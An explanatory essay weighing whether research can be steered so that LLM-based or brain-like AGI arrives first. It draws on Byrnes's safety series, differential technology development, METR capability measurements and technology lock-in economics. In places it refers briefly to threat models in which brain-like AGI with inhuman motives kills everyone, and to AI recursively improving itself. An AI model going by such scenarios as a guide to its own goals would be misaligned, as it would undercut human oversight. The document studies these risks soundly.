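# Brain-like or LLM-based AGI first: can research be steered between them, and would steering help?

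## What are the two research paths, and what does it mean to steer between them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the intellectual work of people and organisations on its own. Transformative AGI would do that work well enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Two research paths might lead to it. One extends large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The other would use a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Nobody has yet worked out what that algorithm is. People disagree about how close LLMs are to AGI and whether they can reach it.

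If both paths can lead to AGI, which one gets there first might matter a good deal for safety. Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* introduces as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has argued this more directly than most. He has written a long online series on what could go wrong with AGI that works on the brain's principles. He thinks researchers should decide which kind of AGI they want the world to end up with, then choose their work so that it arrives before worse kinds.

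### How developers build an LLM

An LLM starts out as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers ("weights"), which developers first train to imitate human text. The network processes an enormous body of this text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token the human author actually wrote. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token the author wrote and p is the probability the network gave it based on all the preceding tokens. The penalty for a token is zero if the network gave it a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if the network gave it a probability of 1 in 100.

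That formula measures only how well the predictions fit what people wrote, not whether the text is true or useful. But predicting the next line of a proof or a quarrel takes some understanding of mathematics or of people. A network that can predict text can also produce it, one token at a time.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person comparing two answers or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers also have the model write out its reasoning before it answers (its "chain of thought") and connect it to tools and memory. The LLM-based path is the bet that doing more of all this will lead to AGI.

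In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his 2026 announcement of a revision to the series, Byrnes writes that LLM capabilities come "overwhelmingly from imitation learning". He stresses how odd this process is, and he knows of nothing like it in biology. An LLM's predictions of what a person would write directly become what it writes, whereas a person who copies a friend does so because she wants to, and has to work out how.

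Imitation may be becoming less important, though. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements increasingly come from "post-training", the refinement that follows the initial training. That is compatible with Byrnes's claim, since most of what an LLM can do could still come from imitation even if a growing share of the new gains does not. But the contrast between the two paths depends heavily on imitation, so it weakens as developers rely on imitation less.

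### What makes an AGI brain-like

Byrnes describes the other path, brain-like AGI, in the first post of his series, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (last revised in June 2026). Humans have general intelligence because of certain ingredients in the brain and its environment. In his scenario, researchers write code with similar ingredients, and the code can do the intelligent things people do, for the same underlying reasons. This counts as brain-like AGI whether the researchers reverse-engineer the ingredients from the brain or reinvent them, so a laboratory that had never employed a neuroscientist could build it without meaning to. Whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer, is a separate project.

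A brain-like AGI would resemble the brain in its algorithms. It wouldn't need spiking neurons (artificial neurons that fire in pulses, as biological ones do) or any special hardware. Byrnes draws an analogy with early flight. The Wright brothers studied large soaring birds closely, but they left out the flapping and borrowed the propeller from airships. Byrnes grants that the brain is far more energy-efficient than a chip but thinks this hardly matters. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A server drawing a thousand times as much would cost about $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, well under the $14.25 minimum wage in Massachusetts when he did the calculation. He also argues that if intelligence turns out to require something like a body or hormones, programmers can simulate it.

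He does care about a division of labour. *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series, divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch, meaning that it starts life with nothing useful stored in it, like an untrained neural network. The Learning Subsystem learns from scratch, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution built in its drives and reflexes.

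Byrnes argues that the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem together run a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet managed to write down. Model-based reinforcement learning means learning a model of the world and using it to plan actions that should earn reward. For example, a woman walking home hungry has learned that there is a bakery round the corner, that it shuts at six, and that there is soup in her fridge. She imagines going to the bakery, imagines going straight home, and does whichever seems better. If the bread is stale, she will think less of the bakery tomorrow. Everything she knows about bakeries and soup is in the Learning Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem has circuits that make eating while hungry rewarding and burning one's tongue unpleasant, but it has no information about bakeries. Without those circuits, she would have no reason to prefer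 the bakery to an empty street.

These innate circuits act as a reward function, the rule that scores what a learning system does or thinks and so shapes what it comes to want. Byrnes holds that every human desire comes directly or indirectly from this function, including compassion and the love of justice. One of his arguments uses MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning with a model it has learned. If its reward function always returned zero, it would make random moves forever and never start to pursue justice. He also points to rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability as well as aggression. The rodent work is decent evidence that some social drives are innate. Byrnes fully expects that the human sense of justice also comes from innate drives, but the rodent work falls far short of showing this.

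The programmers of a brain-like AGI could therefore write any reward function into its source code. They could use the learning method of the human cortex and leave out everything that makes people care about each other. So "brain-like" describes how such a system would think and implies very little about its motives. By default, Byrnes expects those motives to be radically inhuman. He also expects them to be dangerous, but that conclusion needs a further argument.

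Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes himself says that computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, would mostly accept the idea, but that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject it, as would Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind with probabilistic programs. If the objectors are right and evolution built a lot of structure into the cortex, then a general learning algorithm is a smaller part of human intelligence than Byrnes supposes, and finding it would be a smaller step toward AGI.

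The border between the paths is also blurrier than their names suggest. When a reader asked where it lies, Byrnes said the biggest single difference is probably whether a system does "actor-critic" model-based reinforcement learning, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. He added that a thousand different designs fit that description. An earlier version of his first post also listed an ingredient he thought popular algorithms mostly lacked: thoughts that combine an immediate action with longer-term predictions and flexible plans. Byrnes deleted that passage after a reader asked whether an LLM agent planning in its chain of thought might qualify. He said he still believed something like it, but that stating it precisely would take work.

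Some people go further and say that brains work by basically the same principles as today's machine learning. Byrnes disagrees, but if they were right, there would be only one path.

### Differential technology development

The idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive is much older than AI. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces what may be the earliest case to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and they spread knowledge of defensive warfare so that attacks would be less likely to be worthwhile. The modern term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandberg credits it to a 2014 book, but it already appears in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002).

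Bostrom wrote that a technology is probably impossible to prevent if it is feasible and there is a lot of money in it. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could kill everyone if the banned technology is nanobots that replicate themselves in the wild. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed a policy he called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

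Bostrom's application of the idea to AI looks strange now. He wanted to hasten superintelligence because its dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway and it could help with other dangers, above all those of nanotechnology. He allowed one main exception, which shows that the idea included a choice between routes to superintelligence from the start. If it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds rather than through AI, it could be better for nanotechnology to come first, since it would make uploading much easier.

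The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all get invented eventually. Sandberg takes seriously the conjecture, also Bostrom's, that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. But whatever arrives first tends to attract the investment, and it often sets the standards and shapes the law for what follows. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and says that if they had come before, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics.

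Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's phrase into a set of options for governments and funders. They recommend delaying or halting technologies that increase risk. They also recommend speeding up protective technologies, which their summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, divides into safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself, and defensive technologies, which reduce its harm without changing it. The third option is to speed up substitutes that bring similar benefits with less risk, with clean energy as the standard example.

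All of these apply to AGI. Someone who thought brain-like AGI the more dangerous kind could decline to fund or publish work on the cortex's learning algorithm. They could fund research into what belongs in the reward function (a safety technology) or help protect the world against engineered pandemics (a defensive approach, which Byrnes favours). Or they could try to make sure that LLMs reached AGI first. Choosing between AGI paths is mainly this last kind of move, substitution, because people want AGI for its intellectual work, and either path would supply it.

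The fit isn't perfect. Petroleum products displaced whale oil because people no longer needed whale oil once they had them. An LLM-based AGI might still leave people with plenty of reason to build a brain-like one, if it could do more. AGI is also about as general-purpose as a technology can be, and Sandberg warns that this sort of steering is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and usually a mixture of good and bad.

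It is also not obvious which technology deserves which label. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) collects cases where well-informed people each found the answer obvious but disagreed about what it was. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's missile shield, which sounds defensive, would make an American first strike more likely because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom counted work on superintelligence as protective in 2002, but Nielsen suspects that few people would today. The same problem arises with the AGI paths, because making LLMs more capable counts as developing a safer substitute if brain-like AGI is the greater danger, but is the work to slow down if LLMs are.

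Nielsen also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which he finds worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or considerably delayed some kinds of reactor technology by making them too expensive to pursue, without any law against them. So someone trying to steer research might slow a path down without having to close it.

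Sandbrink and colleagues have scaled back their claims. The first abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) presented the idea as a principle of responsible innovation. The December 2023 revision presented it as one lens among others, a way to generate options that would then need wider scrutiny.

### Byrnes's case for choosing by destination

Byrnes applies the idea to AGI in a section on why anyone should work on AGI safety now. His list of possible ways to build an AGI includes several variations on the brain-like kind, several on today's deep learning, and whole brain emulation, any of them with or without brain-computer interfaces. Not all of these will be feasible, he says, but probably more than one will. Researchers are already choosing among them based on what will get them a job, a promotion, or a paper in a good journal.

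He thinks researchers should ask what kind of AGI people eventually want, and then try to make it happen before the inferior alternatives. A researcher who picks whatever looks interesting and promising, like everyone else, will only help the field get slightly sooner to where it was already going.

This is a persuasive complaint about how people choose research topics, but it doesn't show that choosing differently would work. Conformists speed the field along its present course, but that isn't evidence that dissenters can change the course, and Byrnes himself gives some reasons for doubt. When people say that "we" will simply stop building AGI if it proves dangerous, he points out that "we" means many thousands of researchers across the world who disagree about practically everything and answer to no common authority, some of them in secret military laboratories. He also warns that a correct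 argument against some AGI design might take decades to win general acceptance, as evolution and plate tectonics did. He concludes that the arguing should start early, but his warning also implies that steering by persuasion is slow, perhaps too slow if one of the paths is short.

Byrnes regards brain-like AGI as a threat to prepare for, although people often assume that he wants it, since he spends his career on it. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, not to a rocket-safety engineer who loves rockets. He says he expects brain-like AGI will "probably kill us all", and he thinks it is well over 50 per cent likely that the world will eventually have AGI brain-like enough for his series to be very relevant. His recommendation to choose a path by its destination is therefore not an argument for the brain-like path.

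He is cautious about recommending any path. He has preliminary ideas about what to accelerate so that brain-like AGI goes better, but he would first speed up research into what should be accelerated. His example of an open question is whether brain-like AGI would be prone to catastrophic accidents at all. This is a sensible priority for someone who might be wrong about the direction, but work on both paths will continue while people study them.

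Sandbrink and colleagues say that differential technology development is useful in practice only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and influence when it is developed. They find that both are sometimes possible. For AGI, this raises the questions of whether anyone can change which path gets there first and which order would be better. These are easy to confuse, but answering one doesn't answer the other. Someone may be right that LLM-based AGI should come first and have no way to bring it about. A funder with real influence over the order could favor the wrong one, which would be worse than having no influence.

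## Which path is closer to AGI at the end of 2026?

LLMs are well ahead on every available measure, partly because there is no brain-like system to measure. But if LLMs stall short of AGI, as Byrnes expects, brain-like AGI could still come first, however long it takes. Which path is closer therefore depends on how far LLMs can go and how long the search for an alternative will take.

### What LLMs can do now

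The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long the people took. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

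METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that trend held, in about 20 months models could finish tasks that take a person a working year, which is about fifty times as long.

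These figures are less reliable than they look. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the change shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though the models hadn't changed. The estimates also depend heavily on the success rate used. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6. At 80 per cent success, its horizon is about 70 minutes, which is probably the more relevant figure for deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

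Another measure of how close LLMs are to AGI is how much they speed up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which makes Claude, looking at internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate rests on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The figure drops to 1.4 when every developer's models are included.

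Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR guesses AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, excluding the newest unreleased models. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's.

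Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

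People are still running this research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the models as research assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more, and reports OpenAI's aim of building an AI researcher by March 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more alarmed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help, less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

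### Reasons to doubt a fast finish

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

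This matters because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Much of a researcher's skill is in choosing new research directions, which nobody can test quickly. The trend in time horizons comes mostly from tasks that a computer can check.

The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data released by OpenAI and Google on how often their models succeed at real tasks inside the companies, he calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Time horizons estimated from general capability scores are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the adjusted OpenAI figure.

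Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. The size of the gap may not matter much anyway, since a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Naam also claims that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which is more worrying for anyone expecting AGI soon. If that continues, the gap won't close, but the claim rests on only a few months of data from one company.

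Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Both could be right, since training compute is only one input, but the disagreement makes the 80 per cent figure seem unreliable.

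The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that firms have been slow to use AI because it lacks capabilities they need, and that blaming the usual delays with new technology is an excuse. He still expects AGI within a decade or two. Someone can therefore doubt that LLMs are close to AGI and still think it will arrive soon by the standards of most planning.

### Why Byrnes thinks LLMs will stop short

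Byrnes proposes a demanding test in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). An AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, without human intervention. Humans have done this without help from a more intelligent species. He says LLMs can do parts of this, but a person has to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project coherent. He expects this to remain true no matter what tools, reinforcement learning or scale developers add. He states this belief without arguing for it there, and says he could be wrong.

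Byrnes expands on this argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a March 2026 post. Continual learning usually means that a system keeps learning from new experience while in use, and retains what it learns. Byrnes thinks people who work on LLMs define it too narrowly. They worry about the model losing track of information, so they give it better notes or a longer context window (the text it can take into account at once). He wants the model to gain new knowledge, including new ways of thinking about the world. Better notes can't replace that, just as an excellent filing system can't replace the twenty years a fifteen-year-old would need to become a world expert.

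In his main thought experiment, a program learns the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random moves, and an update rule changes its weights after each bit of experience, so it gets better over a million steps. A transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, is then trained to imitate the whole record of this learning. The question is whether the transformer, playing with its weights frozen, would keep improving for another ten million moves, until it was far better than anything it saw in training.

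Byrnes says no, because the original program improved by changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by searching all possible programs for the learning algorithm, but a transformer searches a much narrower range. Byrnes therefore thinks a model can copy what a learner knew, and even what it knew a month later, but not the process by which it would keep learning new things.

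He uses linear algebra to make the same point about LLMs. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from an LLM's training data, then put some textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that went beyond the books. Each sentence would connect one meaningless term to another. The model has a fixed number of layers to process the terms before it outputs the next token, and it then repeats the process with the same weights. A human student would be just as lost on the first day, but her brain would change as she studied, and after some weeks she would understand the sentences.

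### How well the argument survives 2026

The best reply on the page comes from a commenter called Alex, who argues that writing tokens lets the results of a model's last layer flow back into its first. A capable model could write itself an explanation of matrices that its early layers can use straight away, then build on that. Alex agrees that current models are bad at this, but thinks reinforcement learning could train them to write explanations suited to their own workings. Byrnes answers that such notes only add pages to the textbook, which won't help if no textbook could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that has never encountered matrices.

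Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides are relying on intuition about how much a network can do in one pass. That amount is growing, though. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's 50 per cent horizon without any chain of thought was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. The estimate for Astra is rough because it scored near the tests' maximum, and the tests don't show whether it could learn a whole unfamiliar subject. Still, the limit that Byrnes relies on seems to be loosening quickly.

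Other readers looked for a network that had already learned, by imitation, how to learn. One offered a paper in which a frozen network seemed to outdo the learner it had copied. Byrnes suspected that the network had been trained on the learner's later, better play and had simply picked up good moves. The reader conceded that he had misread the graph, but still thought some related work showed a network that had learned how to learn. Another reader trained a small network to imitate a rule for choosing among slot machines. It trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning up to the hundredth. Although this was a toy example and the network wasn't a transformer, the result suggests that the ceiling isn't absolute in principle. Byrnes accepts that a network with a big enough changing memory could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but he doesn't believe anyone could train one in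 practice to do it on the scale AGI would need.

METR's week-long horizon doesn't necessarily count against Byrnes's view. When a commenter argued that eight-hour tasks seem to require some learning, Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new. That is a fair point, but it means that even very long horizons are compatible with his view, as long as the tasks recombine familiar ideas. Passing his company test would count against his view, but a working week is still a long way from that. The models' poor performance at designing evaluations fits what he says, but it could also be because developers haven't yet found a good way to train judgement.

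Byrnes says his post proves less than he believes, and he warns readers not to conclude from it that LLMs can't reach superintelligence. Alex points out that AI research already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy gains left, so models might automate it without inventing a field as new as linear algebra once was. The speed-up at Anthropic somewhat supports this. The post's argument is also about models with frozen weights, and developers don't have to keep the weights frozen. Byrnes expects someone to invent real continual learning eventually, as ordinary code that keeps updating a network. He doubts that a closed system of LLMs could use such updates to teach itself new concepts, but the post doesn't argue for that.

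So Byrnes has a good case that today's LLMs lack something important, and a much weaker one that developers can't add it.

### Who is looking for the brain's algorithm

The largest known effort is at the Astera Institute, a non-profit founded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb and the biologist Seemay Chou. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced more than $1 billion for the work over the coming decade. George, who leads the effort, came from Google DeepMind. He had earlier worked at Numenta on a theory of how the neocortex learns and co-founded Vicarious, which became known for breaking the distorted-text puzzles websites use to keep out bots. His research lead, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, also came from DeepMind.

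Astera has a separate neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, with more than $600 million over a decade. Tsao studies how the brain represents faces and objects. Her group wants to record neural activity on a large scale, work out the neural code, then test its theory by writing patterns back into the brain. George's group would turn the findings into AI designs. Forbes reported in *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026) that George hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of the year, and that Astera plans to publish its research openly. McCaleb expects the result to be safer and more capable, which Byrnes would dispute.

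Byrnes is a research fellow at Astera, whose programme relies on his view that transformers are the wrong algorithm, so his job may bias him towards that view. But he has also written that he desperately hopes the people trying to work out the cortex's algorithm keep failing until there is a much better plan for making it safe. He would be unlikely to write that if he were trying to promote Astera's programme.

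Astera's two programmes together come to around $160 million a year. By Byrnes's account, LLM companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data alone, more than ten times as much. The gap reflects most investors' belief in the LLM path, but it may not predict which path will reach AGI first, because Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI needs an idea far more than it needs computing power.

The idea isn't obviously close, either. Byrnes says researchers have dozens of mutually contradictory theories about the layers of the cortex, and that the simulations built on them are toys. Researchers have worked on the problem for decades, and they have no equivalent of METR's chart to show whether they are getting closer.

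Some well-funded laboratories have moved away from LLMs without trying to copy the brain. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised $1 billion for AMI, which develops "world models", internal representations of how the world works. Forbes described AMI as moving in a similar direction to Astera, where Lázaro-Gredilla's job is also to build world models. AMI could still end up with brain-like AGI, since Byrnes counts reinventing the brain's methods as well as copying them. A world model alone isn't enough, because much also depends on how the system plans and what goals it has. Until these laboratories have a working design, nobody can say for sure whether it is brain-like.

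### How long might a new paradigm take?

In May 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that doubts about LLMs don't imply that AGI is far away, though people who doubt LLMs often conclude that it is. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared in 2017 and was nine years old, so the rule gives even odds that something equally revolutionary will arrive within another nine years.

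The rule can also give the odds for any other period. Call the paradigm's age *a* and its total lifetime *T*. Suppose we are looking at it at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction already past, *a/T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The paradigm will last at least another *t* years if *T* is more than *a + t*, which means that *a/T* is less than *a/(a + t)*. The chance of that is simply *a/(a + t)*. So the chance that a successor arrives within *t* years is what remains:

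P(successor within *t* years) = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

With *a* = 9, this gives 10 per cent within one year, 25 per cent (3/12) by year three, 50 per cent (9/18) by year nine and 75 per cent by year 27. Alexander also considers a deeper change, as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010. With *a* = 16, the figure reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years.

In 2025, Byrnes guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away. Alexander's rule gives a new paradigm about a 36 per cent chance within 5 years and 74 per cent within 25. The rule makes an early arrival somewhat more likely than Byrnes's guess does, but the two estimates are broadly similar.

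The calculation assumes that we have arrived at a random moment and know nothing else, but we do have other evidence, and it is mixed. Alexander notes that AI has far more researchers than it used to and that AIs are starting to help them, so he thinks the next advance should come sooner than the rule predicts. But he also says that the big laboratories won't risk new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale, which would slow the search, at least at the best-funded labs.

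The answer also depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander lists chain of thought, from 2024, among the landmarks. If AGI needs only another advance of that size, *a* is 2, and there is a 25 per cent chance of getting it within eight months. If it needs a change as deep as neural networks, which he dates to the 1950s, *a* is about 70, and it takes 23 years to reach the same chance. He chooses 2017 and 2010 because critics such as LeCun usually say the field went wrong with LLMs, and because the brain is itself a neural network. But this choice is a judgement about AI that can't be tested with the formula, because it is one of the inputs.

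The next paradigm might not be brain-like, and AGI might need further paradigms after it. Alexander expects a short delay between discovery and full use, because laboratories already have the computing power that took years to assemble for transformers. He may well be right, but his estimate is still best read as an answer to people who think "LLMs won't get there" means "not in my lifetime", rather than as a forecast for the cortex's algorithm.

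### The paths may run together

The two paths partly overlap, because LLM developers also prioritize continual learning, the ability Byrnes says LLMs most lack. Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

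Whether Douglas was right depends on how demanding a standard one uses. The modest approach keeps the weights frozen and improves the model's notes. Products already save summaries of past conversations and load them into the next one, and coding agents keep files of instructions for themselves. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, simply because newer models are better at using their notes. It would make LLMs more useful at work without making them much more like brains.

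Changing the weights during use is a bigger step. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, describes two designs from Google researchers. The first, Titans, adds a memory module to the network and slightly adjusts the module's weights to store surprising inputs. The second, Hope, has blocks of weights that update at different speeds, so that new information can move from the fast blocks to the slow ones. This is partly inspired by how brains consolidate memories.

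In one experiment, a version of Meta's Llama model with these blocks learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model relying on its context window alone lost much of the first language when it learned the second. With three levels of memory, the model kept nearly all of the first language. This is closer to what Byrnes is asking for, but learning to translate a language is still far from founding a science.

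The experiments were also small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model built from scratch had 1.3 billion. When the essay appeared, no leading model learned in this way. Cost is another obstacle. Companies save money by running many users' requests through one shared set of weights, which is harder if the model learns separately from each user.

Heavier reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction, since it makes LLMs less dependent on imitation. Longer training tasks may also reward models for learning something early and using it later. If the weights also kept changing after release, the system would have a learned model of the world, plans, rewards and lasting learning from experience. It might still not use the cortex's algorithm, and Byrnes would probably say it was missing the part that matters, though he hasn't been able to state exactly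 what that part is.

One of the research questions in Astera's *Neuro-AI* is how an agent can learn from experience and keep adapting to a changing environment. Google's researchers worked on much the same question when they modified Llama. If they or their competitors solve it in a commercial LLM, the first brain-like AGI could be an upgraded chatbot.

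## Can anyone change which path gets there first?

People can probably shift the odds somewhat. So few researchers are looking for the cortex's algorithm that one rich donor could speed up the search, but slowing it down would be much harder. A handful of companies or governments could slow LLM progress if they agreed to, but hardly anyone else could affect its pace.

Economists have long studied why research and investment concentrate on one technology and what it would take to shift them to another. Their examples are mostly cars, power stations and energy, which differ from AGI in important ways.

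### How lock-in works

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers can use either side of the road. At first they use both. But the more drivers keep left, the more sensible it is for everyone else to keep left too, and once one side gets far enough ahead, every driver ends up on it. Nobody could have predicted which side, because something as small as a dog running into the road might have decided it.

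Arthur's model applies the same idea to two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, in an order nobody can predict. Half of them start out preferring A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, because makers and users learn from experience, so each person compares:

value of A = *a* + *r* × (number who have already chosen A)

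value of B = *b* + *r* × (number who have already chosen B)

*a* and *b* are what the technologies would be worth to that person if nobody else had adopted them, and *r* is how much value each earlier adopter adds.

Suppose the people who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8, the people who prefer B value it at 8 and A at 7, and each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the option they choose. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises and falls as if decided by coin tosses. But once A is more than 10 adopters ahead, even the people who prefer B choose A, and everyone does so from then on. B needs a lead of more than 20 to win over the people who prefer A. Because A needs a smaller lead, it wins about two times in three.

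Suppose a government wants B to win and offers a subsidy worth 1 point to anyone who chooses it. If the subsidy is available from the start, A needs a lead of 20 adopters to win and B needs only 10, so A's chance of winning falls to about one in three. If the government waits until A is 100 adopters ahead, the same subsidy does nothing. A's lead is then worth 10 points to every newcomer, and even people who prefer B would need a subsidy of more than 9 points to choose it. Arthur therefore thinks timing matters a great deal when technologies improve with use, and he advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process at the outset.

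The winner doesn't have to be the better technology. Arthur's examples include the petrol car, which seems to have gained its decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were briefly better than the steam cars of the day. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and their production runs increased its lead. In 1970, a NASA study concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as an ordinary one and cost no more in fuel. Arthur is rightly careful about such engineering claims, since it is hard to know how good a technology would have become with continued work. Economists have also disputed his more famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, because there is only weak evidence that other layouts are much faster.

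Lock-in isn't inevitable, either. Some technologies get more expensive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, and these tend to share the market. Two technologies that improve with use can also share it if the improvements eventually level off. But *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

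LLMs have many of the features that produce lock-in. Each success brings in more money and engineers, and chip makers design their products around the arithmetic that transformers need. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has called a related effect the "hardware lottery", where a research idea can win because it suits existing chips and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks were held back this way for decades, until researchers found that graphics chips made for video games ran them well. If the cortex's algorithm runs badly on today's chips, it will look worse in early tests than it really is. However, Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that human-level AGI could run on something like one gaming chip, and if he is right, hardware isn't the main obstacle.

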